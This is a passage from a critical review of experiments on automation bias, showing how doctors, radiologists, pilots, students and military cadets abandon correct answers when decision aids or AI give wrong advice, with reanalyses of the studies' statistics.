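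By a similar calculation, the GPs received correct advice after an estimated 181 wrong first answers, and they corrected 68 of them, or 38%. They were therefore almost as willing to abandon a right answer for wrong advice as a wrong answer for right advice. Goddard reached the same conclusion with a different test. Of the 95 switches that changed whether an answer was right, 28% were harmful, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 30% of advice that was wrong. The software seems to have helped because it was right more often than the GPs were, and their ability to spot its mistakes seems to have contributed little. At these switching rates, the software would do more harm than good if it were right in fewer than about 48% of cases.

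Four of the GPs said afterwards that they had found the software unreliable, but two of those four had still made negative switches.

Goddard's marking probably inflated the number of both helpful and harmful switches. Some GPs named a suitable drug at first but gave no dose. If a GP then adopted the correct dose from the software, Goddard marked the first answer wrong, which produced a helpful switch. If the GP adopted an incorrect dose, she marked the first answer right, which produced a harmful one. She did this to record the direction of the change, but it made the mark for the first answer depend on the second. It is unclear how many answers this affected. Recruitment was also difficult. Emails to 3,005 GPs brought only 23 visits to the study website, and the final sample was well short of the 72 GPs she had planned.

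The share of right answers that people abandon is the most informative of the four rates, but it can vary with the tool giving the advice. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, measured it directly in 46 members of the public, who decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two AI tools, both of which were wrong in half of the cases shown. The developers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so the second tool diagnosed dengue far too often. When the advice was wrong and their first answer was right, participants switched 42% of the time with the balanced tool and 25% of the time with the one that favoured dengue. They seem to have noticed a problem with the second tool, but they also ignored most of its good advice, accepting its corrections only 12%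 of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool.

### Students and qualified radiographers

Newer clinical studies use AI that reads images and makes its own mistakes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged each image without the AI's help. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict on whether the examination showed an abnormality, with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on 12 of the study's 21 examinations, and each participant received three at random.

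When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points among students and 14.7 points among qualified radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. Students said the AI had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for radiographers, yet they gained no more from correct advice.

This fits a tendency for less experienced people to follow advice more readily. In Goddard's experiment, GPs with fewer years of practice switched more often, although the difference in negative switches alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The X-ray evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. For the wrong-advice cases, the final figures come from 53 answers by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues also averaged accuracy across examinations. Pooling the answers instead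 reduces the students' loss in accuracy to 6.4 points and leaves the qualified group's at about 4.1, a gap of only about two points.

Another problem with the baseline is that the answers before the AI's feedback concern single images, while the answers after its verdict concern whole examinations of two or more images. Someone might improve simply by seeing a fracture from a second angle. Participants looked at all the images again and gave an answer just before the AI's verdict. Those answers would have been a better baseline, but Rainey and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

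The losses are also net of any wrong answers that participants corrected, so they cannot be compared directly with the older negative switch rates of 6% to 11%.

### Pathologists and anchoring

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with help from an AI model. Half of the estimates in each round were made under a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that proportion of tumour cells.

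The experts moved from the correct side of the threshold to the AI's wrong side in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), and from the wrong side to the AI's correct side in 29. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average distance between the estimates and the true percentages. The experts switched to the wrong side 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown may have made the errors in those cases larger, as they averaged 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it.

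The two-week gap makes people less likely to remember their first answer and defend it, but it also allows more random variation between answers. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and someone who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% a fortnight later without any advice. If the AI's estimate happens to be below the threshold as well, that change counts as automation bias. Nobody in the study made two unaided estimates, and the published count includes only switches towards the AI, so readers can't tell how many of those switches happened by chance.

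Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen. Counting negative switches misses much of this effect. Suppose the true value is 40%, a pathologist estimates 40%, and the AI suggests 10%. For cases where the AI was further from the truth than the expert, the fitted model gives the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.64 and the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.30, and adds a small constant. It would predict a second estimate of about 31%. This is nine percentage points further from the true value but still on the correct side of 25%, so it does not count as a negative switch.

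Across all cases, the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in predicting the second, and the AI's suggestion had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The AI's suggestion and the pathologist's second estimate both depend on what is in the image, which the first estimate captures imperfectly, so the suggestion would help predict the second estimate even if the pathologist had never seen the suggestion. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 arises this way.

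Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is within the older range, and Goddard's 5.2% is just below it. Rosbach and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. It is evidence that clinicians with different aids and tasks sometimes give up right answers. But all of these rates use every case as the denominator, so they could agree even if the clinicians' susceptibility to wrong advice differed greatly. If an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians alone are right in 90% of those, a rate of 7% means that they abandon 78% of the right answers the aid contradicts. If the aid is wrong in 40% of cases and clinicians alone are right in half of those, the same rate means that they abandon 35%. Rosbach and colleagues have released their participants' answers along with the image data, so other researchers could calculate this percentage for pathologists.

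## Imaging experiments with planted errors

Clinicians in the before-and-after studies changed a right answer to a wrong one in roughly 5% to 11% of cases. Experiments on radiologists have produced much larger figures, with accuracy up to 60 percentage points lower when the software was wrong. Radiology suits this research because each image has a reference answer from a biopsy, later scans or the agreement of senior specialists. Experimenters can also attach a wrong suggestion to any image, or pick images on which real software failed, so an hour of reading contains more errors than a clinician might normally see in weeks.

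### Computer-aided detection

The imaging studies in Goddard's review tested computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. Most measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that readers find, and specificity, the share of normal cases that readers correctly call normal. False marks can lower specificity by causing commission errors, and unmarked abnormalities can lower sensitivity by causing omission errors.

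The results were mixed. Goddard lists four studies in which sensitivity and specificity both fell with inaccurate output, and four in which sensitivity rose while specificity fell. In a few others, researchers looked for automation bias and found none. Her grouping is rough. For example, she counts a 2007 study of routine mammography by Fenton and colleagues among those in which both measures fell, but her appendix lists no drop in sensitivity for it. The appendix does list a drop in specificity from 90.2% to 87.2%, and 19.7% more biopsies, after clinics introduced CAD.

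The clearest sign of omission errors comes from Alberdi and colleagues (2004), who set out to study incorrect CAD output. Twenty readers using CAD found 61% of the cancers on average, compared with 73% for 19 readers without it. The miss rate was therefore 39% with CAD and 27% without it, a risk ratio of about 1.4.

At the other extreme, Moberg and colleagues (2001) tested a program that wrongly marked most normal cases (its specificity was 38%), yet all three radiologists had slightly higher specificity with it than without it. Kobayashi and colleagues (1996) found that false marks on chest X-rays did not mislead 16 radiologists, who could also generally find the nodules the software had missed. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the false marks were easy to dismiss because they seldom fell on spots a person would find suspicious.

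Studies in which sensitivity rose and specificity fell are harder to interpret. In a 2008 study of bowel scans by Petrick and colleagues, one radiologist found 12 of 21 small polyps without CAD and 18 with it, but correctly cleared 33 of 39 normal cases without CAD and only 23 with it. False marks may have misled the radiologist, but the same pattern would appear if the radiologist had become more willing to call any image abnormal, even one with no marks. Totals for a whole set of images cannot separate the two explanations, because they combine cases in which the software was right with cases in which it was wrong.

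Ikeda and colleagues (2000) dealt with this by controlling the errors. They showed six novice radiologists the output of 25 simulated CAD programs, whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 100%. The readers' own sensitivity rose and fell with the program's in roughly a straight line, but it fell by less than a point for each point the program lost. Specificity followed the same pattern, so the software influenced the readers, but they did not simply copy it.

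### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image that appeared to come from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

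| Radiologists | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Participants rated every mammogram with a suggestion, either correct or wrong, so the differences between the two conditions include both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues measured both effects, and harm accounted for less than half of the gap between correct and missing alerts.

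Even so, some harm is nearly certain. Someone guessing at random among five categories would be right 20% of the time, and even inexperienced radiologists should do better than that unaided. The radiologists' mistakes also tended towards the suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the average score for bias towards it was 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones.

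The difference may also partly reflect how hard the images were to read. If every radiologist received wrong suggestions for the same 12 mammograms, and those were harder than the other 28, accuracy on them would have been lower whatever the system suggested.

Dividing each difference by the typical standard deviation of the readers' scores gives a standardised effect of about 4.6 for the inexperienced group and 5.2 for each of the other two. The very experienced radiologists lost 23 fewer points than the beginners, but they look slightly more affected on this measure because their scores were closer together. Pooling these results as Hedges' g would therefore hide the main finding about experience.

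### Missed cancers and false aneurysms

An eye-tracking study includes the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This 32-point fall is the harm from the AI's failure to flag these cancers, and it corresponds to about twice as many misses. AuntMinnie's report, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, adds that the readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged them. This supports an attentional explanation, in which people search less thoroughly where the software has found nothing.

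Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied the opposite mistake. They used a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. From a clinic's records, they chose ten scans on which the program had actually made at least one false mark and ten with only correct marks. Nine radiologists read all 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. As in the mammography experiment, they first saw correct examples, five in this case, to build trust.

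The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table shows how often they gave the lowest rating to places that the program had falsely marked.

| Radiologists | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

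The 40-point change among inexperienced readers reflects lost certainty, only some of which led to a wrong diagnosis. A reader who moved from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" still thought there was no aneurysm. When Kim and colleagues counted only ratings of 3 and 4 as a diagnosis, the inexperienced group's specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doubt still mattered, because these readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings with the program and for 9 without it. They also benefited most from the program, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%.

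Each group had only three radiologists, so finding no change among the very experienced is weak evidence that they are immune. If the readings are independent, the 95% interval around zero extends about 24 points in either direction.

### Second readers who distrusted the AI

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI replaces the first. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the second reader saw marks from a commercial AI program or from another radiologist, and whether the reader was told the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes.

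Final decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. On its own, the AI was 74.0% accurate, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI had read first (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). They conclude that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague.

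This apparent reverse of automation bias may just mean that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. They did not know the source of the marks in half of the cases, so their attitude to AI cannot fully explain the result. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that the kind of mistake matters more than its apparent source.

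The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and it seems that the AI had marked all 13. Final sensitivity was 85.2% after an AI reading and 90.7% after a human one. The second readers therefore overruled the AI partly because they doubted it in general, and only partly because they recognised its errors.

Revealing the source raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1% of all cases, including those with nothing to correct. Second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors (48%), counted per breast. They left the other 233 uncorrected, but they always had a first opinion in front of them, so the study cannot show how many of those errors they would have made alone.

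### Why the sizes differ

| Experiment | Errors | Comparison condition | Change when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented | Correct suggestions | Correct ratings down 37 to 60 points |
| Eye-tracking study | Cancers that the AI missed | Same readers without AI | Sensitivity down 32 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Real false marks, selected | Same readers without AI | "Certainly absent" ratings down 0 to 40 points |
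| Alberdi and colleagues | Incorrect CAD output | Other readers without CAD | Sensitivity down 12 points |

Much of the spread comes from the comparison condition, since only the mammography experiment used correct advice as its comparison. Its scoring was also stricter. Readers had to choose the exact BI-RADS category, so a rating one category off counted as wrong even if the patient would have received the same care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on breast imaging, accepted any category in the correct group (benign, intermediate or malignant).

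Real software tends to fail on ambiguous images. Kim and colleagues' program had mistaken loops and branches of normal vessels for aneurysms, and even without it the radiologists were not certain that 34 of the 90 marked places were normal. An experimenter can instead attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most people would read correctly, so accuracy can drop further. But planted errors do not always exaggerate the effect, because an absurd suggestion is easy to reject.

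What readers learn about the aid beforehand probably also matters. Dratsch and colleagues began by showing readers ten correct AI suggestions, whereas Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested warnings directly in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. A strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance on it among people searching mammograms for cancer, but a milder one had no effect.

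How software displays its marks can affect which errors people make. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who always saw the software's marks missed fewer cancers than those who chose when to consult them (26% against 32%) but raised more false alarms (30% against 17%). Wrong marks made performance worse in both groups. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that marks drawn on the image capture attention and cover some of the tissue, which may increase over-reliance more than a written message beside the image would.

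A higher rate of planted errors lowers average accuracy even if readers behave the same way, but it may also change their behaviour. Readers who notice an aid making frequent mistakes may begin to doubt it, and the experiment would then understate how readily they follow an aid's mistakes when those are rare.

Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 (30%) is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This is probably true of most routine work, but commercial tools can do almost as badly on difficult cases. Sossavi and colleagues' AI gave wrong results for 26% of breasts in a sample with many cancers. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues tested a program on children with brittle bones, a condition it was not specifically trained for, and it was wrong in 25% of examinations.

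Pauling and colleagues used every eligible X-ray from a clinic rather than selecting images that the program had misread. Seven radiologists read the images alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with the program. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the program alone was less accurate than they were. When they changed their reading of an image, they moved towards the program's answer 74.6% of the time, and 82.8% of those moves were correct. Because the program was less accurate, the radiologist's first answer was right in most disagreements. If the radiologists had given way at random, fewer than half of their moves towards the program would have been correct.

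This looks like much better judgment than that of the GPs in Goddard's prescribing experiment, who were almost as willing to accept wrong advice as right advice. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the images a second time, however, because no group reread them without the program. The radiologists also missed slightly more individual fractures with the program, an average of 47 out of 206 compared with 41 without it. The program missed 80. If its correct marks did no harm, the missing marks lowered the radiologists' detection of those 80 fractures by at least 7 percentage points. The drop in the eye-tracking study was far larger, at 32 points, even though both figures concern abnormalities that the software failed to flag.

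### From the reading session to the clinic

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of disease than clinical practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, 39% of the women had cancer, compared with the researchers' figure of 0.6% for ordinary screening. At that lower rate, an AI with the sensitivity of the program in their study would miss about one cancer in every 1,000 screens. A radiologist would read hundreds of mammograms that the AI correctly left unflagged before reaching one where it missed a cancer. Sessions with a few dozen images cannot show whether radiologists stay vigilant that long.

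False marks, by contrast, are common in screening. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that with the AI as first reader, 208 women in every 1,000 would be called back for more tests, and only 2.7% of those called back would have cancer. Radiologists who see false marks every day might learn to dismiss them, and might then dismiss some correct ones too.

Misreading a test image doesn't harm a patient, which could make volunteers careless and exaggerate automation bias. But real responsibility can also push people towards the software. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even one they doubted, because of the legal risk of ignoring it, a risk that volunteers in an experiment don't face.

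Trials in real clinics measure the overall performance of AI-supported reading. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported process clearly worked better overall, but these totals do not show how radiologists performed on the cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists could have overlooked many of those cancers because the AI did not flag them, and sensitivity would still have been higher with AI if it helped them find a larger number that they would otherwise have missed.

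## Experiments in aviation, monitoring and military tasks

More than a third of the studies in Goddard's review came from aviation, but none of them entered her pooled estimate. Their tasks are quite unlike the clinical ones. A doctor reading an ECG makes one decision with the evidence in view, whereas a pilot or control-room operator watches several instruments at once, and the aid usually signals when one needs attention. In one well-documented experiment of this kind, the effect was about three times as large as in the clinical meta-analysis, which found 12 extra errors per 100 readings. It was much closer to the effects in medical experiments where software failed to flag a problem.

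### A simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when one gauge or three gauges at once moved into the red. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 of these events in total.

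Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who looked at the instruments could have caught every mistake.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
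|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct announcements | 83.03 right (94%) | 71.85 right (82%) |
| 6 that the monitor failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with wrong instructions | 3.92 followed (65%) | Not measured |
| All 100 | 88.67 right | 83.68 right |

Students with the monitor had a miss rate for unannounced events 38 percentage points higher than students without it. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of about 26 to 49 points. The difference was 29 points in the prescribing experiment when the software failed to warn of an unsafe medicine, and 32 points in the eye-tracking study for cancers that the AI missed.

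Skitka's result is a risk ratio of about 13.6, much larger than the clinical figure of 1.26. Most of the difference comes from the starting error rate, which was 3% in Skitka's study and 42% in the clinical meta-analysis. Hedges' g for Skitka's result is about 1.5.

The 65% for wrong instructions has no such comparison. The unaided students could also have pressed the wrong button, and Skitka could have counted how often they did so at the same six moments. Skitka argues instead that a commission error is logically possible only when there is an aid to follow. The prescribing experiment did have such a baseline. In the cockpit task it would probably have been low, because the gauges showed plainly that nothing was wrong.

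On average, the students thought the monitor gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. They tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the session equally difficult, so the monitor did not free them for other work either. Later experiments suggest several ways in which people can follow a wrong instruction despite good evidence against it. They may check only some of the instruments, see a contradictory reading and discount it, or look straight at the reading without taking it in.

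Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report in their abstract that people without the monitor outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, this is true only of the events that the monitor got wrong. Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor got about five more right. That figure may understate their advantage, because the unaided group's total adds up only if those students received full marks on the six events with wrong instructions (71.85 + 5.82 + 6 = 83.67), although they got 18% of ordinary events wrong.

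Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors, as did the medical students in the prescribing experiment once the errors they made without software are subtracted. This order may not hold in other experiments, because it depends partly on which events the researchers choose. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots opportunities for both kinds of error in simulated flights. A false fire warning calls for a response, while a wrong altitude setting that triggers no alarm is easy to overlook, so a pilot could be prone to one error and resistant to the other.

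### Why a single failure gives an imprecise estimate

Cockpit automation seldom fails, so a realistic experiment lets the aid work properly for a long time and then fail once or a few times. The first failure is especially useful because participants may check the aid more carefully after seeing it fail. But with only one failure, each participant contributes a single yes-or-no result.

Suppose 20 people use an aid that fails once, and eight of them miss the problem. The miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%. If three of 20 unaided people miss the same problem, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 52. That range includes both no effect and an effect much larger than Skitka's. With only one failure, the result may also depend on how noticeable that problem was. The trial in which every resident read the same ECG has this weakness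 too.

Testing each participant on more failures adds less information than it might seem. In Skitka's experiment, the variance of the aided students' scores on the six unannounced events was about three times what it would have been if every miss were independent. This estimate assumes that the unaided students' scores varied only by chance. Some students must have missed most of the six events while others noticed nearly all. In the terms used for the clinical meta-analysis, the design effect is about 3 and the intraclass correlation about 0.4. Six failures per student therefore gave roughly as much information about the average as two independent ones would have.

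Repeated failures do have the advantage of revealing these differences between people. An average miss rate of 41% could mean that everyone misses about two events in five, or that about two people in five miss every event. An experiment with one failure per person cannot distinguish between the two, and the second would matter more to an airline choosing whom to retrain.

### Single tasks and the difficulty of checking

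Many of these experiments involve several tasks at once, which led human factors researchers (who study how people work with equipment) to believe that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. If that were true, much of the aviation evidence would have little relevance to a radiologist reading one scan at a time.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this belief in a systematic review. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 and narrowed 890 papers to 40, six of them in health care. They included only studies in which people made errors while using automation. Participants also had to be able to check the automation and do the task by hand, which excluded cases where following the aid was the only option.

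Lyell and Coiera recorded whether each experiment involved multitasking and rated each task for "verification complexity", or how hard it is to check whether the aid is right. Someone can confirm at a glance that a gauge is in the red, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to go through most of the reasoning that the aid was supposed to save.

Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks. These were typically diagnostic tasks rather than monitoring tasks, and the advice was hard to check. They conclude that the bias depends on cognitive load, the mental effort a decision requires, which can come from one difficult task as easily as from several simple ones.

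The finding that bias occurs in single tasks is well supported, since a few sound examples are enough to show this. The explanation is less certain. If most of the single tasks were diagnoses and most were also hard to check, a review cannot separate the effects of the two features. In the prescribing experiment, which varied task complexity and interruptions directly, neither affected automation bias. The harder scenarios may not have been hard enough to make a difference, but the experiment does not support the idea that load drives the bias.

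The review also cannot show how common automation bias is, because its criteria would have excluded a study in which people used an aid and made no errors. Lyell and Coiera add that researchers report the bias in very different ways and that few tested whether it was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Skitka's comparison of aided and unaided participants is therefore unusually valuable, even though they were undergraduates playing a simple flight game.

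### How reliable an aid has to be

Other researchers have combined results on a more practical question: how often an aid must be right before people perform better with it than without it. In a simple model, this break-even point depends on how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice harms:

break-even reliability = loss when the aid is wrong ÷ (loss when it is wrong + gain when it is right)

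The break-even point for the invented X-ray doctors is 15 ÷ (15 + 20), or 43%. Based on the scores in the NASA report, correct announcements in Skitka's experiment raised performance by about 13 percentage points and the monitor's failures lowered it by about 52, so the break-even point is about 80%. For the GPs in Goddard's prescribing experiment, it was about 48%. Skitka's students needed a much more reliable aid to break even because they were already good at the task, so correct announcements could add little.

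*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on unreliable diagnostic aids, cites a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, among other work, for the finding that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even though they would do better to ignore it. People do rely less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but they may not cut back enough. With a highly reliable aid, people do better than they would alone but worse than if they accepted all of its output, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

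The paper also expresses the threshold as a d′ ("d-prime") of 1.35. This statistic measures how well a person or machine separates real signals from background noise, with 0 meaning no ability. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to 75% accuracy if misses and false alarms are equally common. Two aids can have the same accuracy but different values of d′. For example, if problems occur in 5% of cases, an aid that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has no ability to detect them.

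The 75% threshold concerns total performance, so it does not measure how often people follow wrong advice. The differences between 43%, 48% and 80% suggest that it will not apply to every task. An aid that is right 75% of the time could greatly help people who are right half the time on their own but hinder people who are nearly always right.

### When automation breaks down

In 2014, human factors researchers pooled 18 experiments to test another common belief, that people cope worse with failures when automation does more of the work. They call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall".

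The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, with doing the task by hand ranked lowest. A system ranked higher if it did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage. In medicine, for example, software might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results too. One system ranked above another if people performed significantly better with it, and the two tied if the difference was not significant. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical), and they averaged the values across experiments.

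| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

Consistent with the lumberjack effect, more automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. The evidence for the first result is much stronger (p < 0.001). The second has a p-value of 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction, and about 0.06 on a conventional two-tailed test.

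The researchers' most specific conclusion is that the danger rises sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The average tau for those two was −0.90.

Tau also measures how consistent an order is, not how large an effect is. If each difference was significant, tau would be −1 whether performance fell by 3% or by 50% from one system to the next. The tau of −0.34 therefore cannot be converted into percentage points or a risk ratio and compared with the clinical risk ratio of 1.26.

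A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot knows that it has stopped and has to take over with rusty skills or an incomplete picture of the situation, whereas a pilot who follows a wrong instruction believes that the aid is working. The pooled analysis includes some omission and commission errors, but they are treated as signs of poor awareness, together with questionnaires and tests of what participants knew about the system. The tau of −0.29 for awareness therefore reflects some automation bias along with much else, and four of the 11 experiments showed no relationship.

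### West Point cadets and the general public

Almost all of this research used students or civilian professionals, but military decision aids have raised similar worries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, the public group included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

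Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with the shapes in a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They usually received a suggestion afterward from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, who it came from, and whether that source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

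In the five harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always tell whether the suggestion was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to reject a wrong suggestion.

The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are low partly because the denominator includes trials with correct advice. A further analysis covers only the 870 easy trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. In these trials, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2% of the time (95% interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and the cadets 8.3% of the time (4.4% to 12.1%). The cadets' odds of switching were about 0.39 times the public's (interval 0.19 to 0.81).

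These figures are negative switches as a share of all wrong-advice cases, the same measure that gave 17.3% for Goddard's GPs. Judging by the number of trials, Kahn and colleagues appear to have included those in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. The public were right in 52% of practice rounds and the cadets in 77%. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, the public would have abandoned about 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the cadets about 11%. The public's rate would be almost the same as the GPs' estimated 34%.

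The same problem affects the study's measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of easy trials in both groups and conclude that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to accept correct advice. But only about half of the trials had correct advice, so a 45% rate would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include trials in which people were right from the start and kept their answer.

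The public's practice score of 52% raises a different doubt. With two possible answers, that is barely better than chance, so many of these participants may have been guessing. Abandoning a lucky guess to follow wrong advice is hardly a failure to use good evidence. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's ability well.

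Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, may explain the cadets' lower rate, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become widely familiar, and received a little course credit for taking part. The researchers argue that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in that time. Testing American students at civilian universities in the same year would have better isolated the effect of a military education.

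As in most before-and-after studies, some of the switching may have had nothing to do with the advice, because participants who received no suggestion had no chance to change their answer. The source of the advice made little difference. With correct and incorrect suggestions combined, the public switched 12.1% of the time after advice from the AI and 11.1% after advice from a human analyst. The cadets' rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the apparent automation bias here may largely be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

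Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and it would usually be sensible outside the laboratory. In this experiment, however, suggestions from the source described as extensively tested were wrong just as often as those from the source still in testing.

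## Meta-analyses of overall performance with decision aids and AI

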